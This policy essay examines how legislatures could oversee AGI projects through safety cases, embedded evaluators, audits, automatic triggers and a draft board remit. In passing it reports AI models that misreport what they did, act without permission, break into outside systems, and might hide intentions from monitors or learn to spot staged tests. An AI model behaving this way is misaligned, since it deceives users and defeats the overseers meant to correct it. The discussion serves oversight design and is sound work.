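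A board can't act on an objection it never hears. The night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the officials who gave the final approval never heard the objection. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* describes a similar case. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees told top executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. OpenAI says it takes security reports seriously and has internal channels for them.

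Staff may also fear for their jobs. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the break-in. They allege that the company punished them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders, and that their former colleagues are now more reluctant to speak, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said in a statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. Outsiders haven't seen the evidence and can't tell who is right. A remit could let staff write directly to the board and to legislators, and have an outside body review the dismissal of anyone who did.

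### Safety cases

Even an honest board can only reason from the evidence the project gives it. A safety case, the written argument that a step is safe, puts the burden of proof on the project. But it only has to show that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and someone still has to decide what counts as acceptable.

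The best-known use of safety cases is in offshore oil. On 6 July 1988 gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea, and the fire killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. A government inspector had visited a few weeks earlier and found little wrong. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded in 1990 that operators should have to show how they would control their major hazards, as large chemical plants on land already did. Under regulations made in 1992, a platform can operate only if the regulator has accepted its safety case. On Cullen's recommendation, the government also moved safety regulation out of the Department of Energy, which was responsible for promoting oil production.

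No British platform has had an accident on that scale since, though safety cases aren't the only reason, because operators also installed better shutdown valves and refuges. A safety case can also become a paper exercise. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, found that the manufacturer had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The independent adviser had approved the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for over thirty years.

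OpenAI now wants structured safety documents before any of its largest reinforcement learning runs continue. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, calls a full safety case an aspiration. The company doubts that a safety case for AI can be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

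*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes in detail some strong checks in the guidelines. A colleague of the team making the case for a training run must write a dissent that looks for flaws in it, and the team must respond. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. The company must keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do and give auditors enough access to check the case. After a serious incident, it must publish what it found.

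However, all three people with a veto work for OpenAI, so the company is in the same position as the Department of Energy before Piper Alpha. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz praises the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give vetoes to OpenAI's board and technical staff.

### Evaluators inside the building

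An outsider can't judge a safety case without seeing what it leaves out. For this reason, Dario Amodei promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's systems. The agreements OpenAI signed in November gave evaluators less access than Altman had promised.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the arrangement with the most detail. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims, which would form part of any safety case:

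- training didn't reward the models for subverting their developers' controls
- tough tests don't provoke them into doing so
- they haven't tried it while OpenAI's staff were using them
- if a model did plan it, monitors could see this in its reasoning

Suppose Apollo is 90% confident that the models don't subvert controls and 90% confident that monitors would notice if they did. If errors in those two judgements were independent, the chance of undetected subversion would be 1%. But a model that can hide its intentions in tests could probably hide them from monitors too, and if both judgements always failed together, the chance would be 10%. Evaluators working inside the company are better placed to find out which figure is closer to the truth than someone who reads only the finished safety case.

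The main complaints in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) are that assessors can't see OpenAI's internal messages and that Apollo's staff must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee it hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replies that nobody has set standards for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

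Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* adds that none of the four organisations involved will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, which is probably what a legislator would most want to know. Transluce has only six weeks and can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

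Apollo did secure a useful right, which it calls "meta-transparency", to disclose how OpenAI limits what it can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then say publicly how the removal affected its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

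METR's review of Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what inside access can achieve. Between August and October, its researchers studied internal data and interviewed staff to learn whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use, though with a lot of uncertainty. No outsider could have estimated this from published test scores, because the analysis included unreleased models.

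Anthropic then exercised its right to remove most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than it would like. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but not against letting a few legislators read it in private.

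METR seems to have reached its own conclusions. It published them in the month Anthropic planned to list its shares, less than two months after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR accepts no payment for such work but does accept access to models. The companies decide whether to invite it back, so it could still lose future invitations by offending them.

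### The White House Accord

Six American companies have promised outside audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and their executives signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine lists the four layers of control that the Accord asks of them:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they follow their developers' intentions, and that stop them from hacking into systems
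- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which hears from the internal team and the auditors

The structure is sensible, and banks have something similar. But the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. It sets no penalty and names nobody to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign. It also reports that Trump was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, without saying who would sit on it or how it would work.

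Trump has since created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He told it to make sure that America continues to lead the world in the technology, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A body with that task is unlikely to press hard for a pause. The force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of the announcement on 4 October, or by the start of February, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

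On 3 December task force officials met the signatories and agreed dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to set up its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. The companies committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they should check against.

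OpenAI says that its November agreements support its commitments under the Accord. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, so the companies that have to meet its standards would also write them.

State governments have gone to court. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing ChatGPT further until third parties had approved its safeguards.

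Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, makes the auditors' criticism that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an audit firm might even assess controls it had helped design. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the auditors.

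Schellman sells accredited AI audits, as the article discloses, and rules on qualifications would bring it customers and keep out some competitors. But good evidence supports her point about conflicts of interest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment, published in 2013, in which a central fund paid the auditors, the researchers assigned them to factories at random, and other inspectors rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

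The case for accreditation is weaker. Arthur Andersen was a licensed accounting firm when it approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, while earning more from Enron for other services than for the audit. AI auditors also have much weaker evidence to work with than accountants do. Evaluators interviewed in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) say that test results often can't predict how a model will behave in the real world. A legislature would probably gain more by choosing and paying the auditors itself than by requiring them to be accredited.

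### A veto without a public number

The day before the signing, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more often dishonest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

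This is the best example so far of a project refusing to release its own model on safety grounds. OpenAI made the decision by comparing the new model with the old one, without a published limit that the model had broken. An AGI board could do the same without agreeing on an absolute level of safety. But a standard of "no worse than the last one" can allow total harm to grow. If each version misbehaves on a 20% smaller share of its tasks but does twice as many tasks, the number of misbehaviours rises by 60%.

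OpenAI also gave up fairly little by cancelling. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hopes to reuse the same underlying model for later versions. Altman called the cancellation normal business, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users. Vetoing a model that the company needed to keep up with a rival would have been a harder test.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the company's safety bodies were decisive in the veto. OpenAI says that its internal advisory group "may" review such decisions and that the charity's safety committee may oversee them. A legislator would want to know who proposed the veto, who opposed it and what the test results were. Without those details, she knows that OpenAI stopped one model but not whether it should have stopped others.

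### Triggers, terms and expiry dates

A legislature can reduce a board's discretion by deciding in advance what must happen when something goes wrong. Under OpenAI's training guidelines, for example, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Anyone with the records can check whether the run paused.

Such triggers can respond too late. Since 1991 American law has required bank regulators to step in when a bank's capital falls below fixed ratios. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office found that these triggers had done little to prevent losses in the financial crisis, because capital usually falls only after a bank has been in trouble for some time. Silicon Valley Bank's official ratios still looked healthy the week it failed. An AGI project's triggers should therefore depend on whether its safeguards are working, rather than on whether harm has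 occurred.

Legislators also have powers over the board's members and over the law that created it:

| | What legislators gain | Who could defeat it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed, staggered terms** | No single government picks every member | A government that leaves posts empty | A US board that hears federal employees' appeals had too few members to decide cases from 2017 to 2022 |
| **Dismissal only for cause** | They can punish misconduct without punishing unpopular decisions | Courts that strike down the protection | In June 2026 the Supreme Court kept it for Fed governors but not for trade commissioners |
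| **Public override** | They can reverse a decision, but must defend doing so | A government in a race, which may use it often | Australia's Treasurer could long overrule the central bank by explaining why to Parliament, but none had done so by 2025 |
| **Expiry date** | They must review the regime to renew it | Legislators who renew it in a hurry | Congress renewed Section 702, a surveillance law, in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and added limits the last two times |

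An override clause would be riskier in an AGI project than in a central bank. An Australian treasurer who overruled the central bank could expect bond investors to react within hours, and the bank could change its interest rate again the next month. If an override led an AGI project to release a model and thieves copied it, nobody could reverse the release.

### If the project is secret

Most of these checks work only if the board can publish something. A government-run project would probably classify its work, as the Manhattan Project did, and closed committees would replace public hearings. The closest comparison is the oversight of intelligence agencies.

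In the mid-1970s, a Senate investigation revealed that American agencies had spied on citizens and plotted to kill foreign leaders. Congress then set up a permanent intelligence committee in each chamber. The committees' members can see classified material, and the law requires the agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed". But for the most sensitive covert operations, the President can tell only eight congressional leaders.

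Congressional oversight of the CIA has a mixed record at best. In 2002 the CIA began interrogating prisoners with methods that included waterboarding. It told a few leaders in Congress, but the full Senate Intelligence Committee was first briefed in September 2006, hours before President George W. Bush revealed the programme in a speech. The committee's staff later read more than six million pages of CIA records and found that the agency had repeatedly misled Congress about how effective the methods were. The committee published a summary in December 2014.

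Knowing about a problem may not be enough, either. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". As a member of the committee, Wyden knew the answer was wrong but couldn't say so without revealing a secret. The public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the agency's documents.

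The committee learned much more by reading the CIA's records than by listening to its briefings, so a committee overseeing a secret AGI project should have the right to read the project's files and technical staff who can understand them. It also needs something like Apollo's right to explain its limits. The law could require it to publish a short statement every year answering the same questions, such as whether the board had given it every document it asked for and whether it was satisfied with the board's decisions. A "no" would alert voters to a problem without revealing to rivals what it was.

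A committee might still go easy on the project. Its members would share the project's secrets and perhaps its sense of competing against another country, and no journalist or academic could point out what they missed. Clayton's appointment shows that the American government is already giving its top intelligence official the job of coordinating AI policy.

### A draft remit

A legislature could combine several of these instruments in one short law:

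1. The board shall prevent severe harm from the project's systems. Subject to that, it shall help the public to benefit from them.
2. The board shall approve a training run or a new use only if it finds, for written reasons, that the safeguards would hold even if the system were trying to defeat them.
3. A public laboratory that answers to the legislature shall publish three indicators every month.
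4. If an indicator crosses its line, the board's chair shall publish a letter within 14 days, and another every three months until the indicator recovers. The letter shall explain what happened and when, what the board has stopped or changed, and whether any member disagreed.
5. Every year, reviewers whom the legislature's auditor chooses and pays shall read the full files on a random sample of the board's decisions and publish their findings, with a secret annex for a committee of legislators.
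6. Only the legislature may change the indicators and their lines. The law shall expire after five years.

The second clause requires the board to assume the worst about the system and decide whether the safeguards would still work, so the board doesn't have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. This is still a judgement, but engineers can test parts of it, for example by telling a model to evade its monitors.

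The figures in this table are only for illustration:

| Indicator | Line | How the laboratory measures it |
|---|---|---|
| **Break-ins** | Any outside system that the project's agents enter without permission | It checks the project's records and reports from outsiders |
| **Alarm test** | Monitors catch fewer than 90% of staged violations | It hides the violations among records of ordinary work |
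| **Overdue repairs** | More than five safety problems still unresolved after their deadlines | It keeps the list of problems that reviewers have found |

The alarm test is modelled on covert tests of airport security. In 2015 news leaked that undercover testers working for the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had got mock weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The government quickly moved the head of the screening agency to another job. The number was easy to understand, and the agency hadn't produced it. An AGI project's staff couldn't improve their result by looking away, because every staged violation they missed would count against them. But the test would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that the laboratory had thought of, and a monitor might learn to recognise staged violations.

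The random sample in the fifth clause would have a fair chance of catching careless work. If the board made 40 decisions in a year and reasoned badly about four of them, a random sample of ten files would have about a 70% chance of including at least one of the four, and a sample of twenty about a 95% chance. The board couldn't give the sampled files special preparation, because it wouldn't know in advance which ones the reviewers would pick.

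OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach of 19 June by 12 August. Under this remit, the break-ins indicator would have crossed its line that day, and the chair's letter would have been due by 26 August. That is about two weeks before OpenAI emailed the Australian agency and four weeks before the public found out. The agency would have needed a private warning before the letter so that it could close the gap.

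Legislators could then have asked why the breach had gone unnoticed for 54 days and looked up the alarm test results for June and July. If the result was 60%, the chair would already have owed them a letter about weak monitoring, perhaps before OpenAI knew about the breach. If it was 95%, the staged violations can't have resembled what the agent did, and the laboratory would have had to add new ones to the test.

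The remit wouldn't have stopped the agent. It would also have given OpenAI's staff a reason to delay recording the breach, since the record would start the 14 days. The law could make concealing an incident grounds for dismissal, but not the incident alone. The yearly reviewers would then compare the date in the letter with the security team's messages. Two years without a letter could mean that the project was safe, or that staff had become better at keeping things out of the records.

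### Is a good process enough?

People who think that process accountability is sufficient can point to judges. Most democracies insulate judges from politicians and hold them to account through open hearings, written reasons and appeals rather than a target. Psychologists have also found that accountability for process can improve decisions. In a 1999 review of the research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they will have to justify their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who learn this only after deciding tend to defend what they have already done.

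An AGI board wouldn't fully meet these conditions. It would know whether the government wanted a model released. A judge also hears from two opposing sides, each with a reason to expose the other's weak points, whereas the board would hear mainly from the project. OpenAI's rule that a colleague must write a dissent partly supplies an opponent, but the colleague has the same employer. The losing side in court can also appeal, but if the board wrongly approved a dangerous model, nobody might discover the mistake until the model had caused harm.

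Others hold that a board without a checkable goal shouldn't be insulated from elected control. Tucker's conditions for delegation support this view, because they require a goal that outsiders can monitor. Checking a board's process isn't enough, because a bad board can follow a good one. The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case and an independent adviser before it was lost, and supervisors had put their warnings about Silicon Valley Bank in writing before it failed. A legislature that finds such a failure in a yearly review can criticise the board, but it has to wait for members' terms to end if the law protects them from dismissal over a bad judgement.

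The counter-argument is that politicians would be no easier to check. A minister running the project would also lack a single number to be judged by and would have a stronger reason to rush, and voters would have to judge the minister's safety record at an election about many other things. Both sides mostly agree that outsiders should read the files, but they disagree about whether to trust the board until the outsiders have finished.

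A legislature could protect the board's refusals more than its approvals. A refusal would stand unless legislators voted in public to overturn it, while an approval would also need the signature of a minister whom voters can remove. A race to build AGI creates pressure to approve, so the board needs its independence most when it refuses. Approvals have reason to need a second signature because a wrong one may be irreversible. These rules would make the board more cautious than one whose decisions were final, and patients waiting for a new medicine would be among those harmed by the delay. The rules would also do little good if the minister signed whatever the board approved and legislators routinely overturned its refusals.
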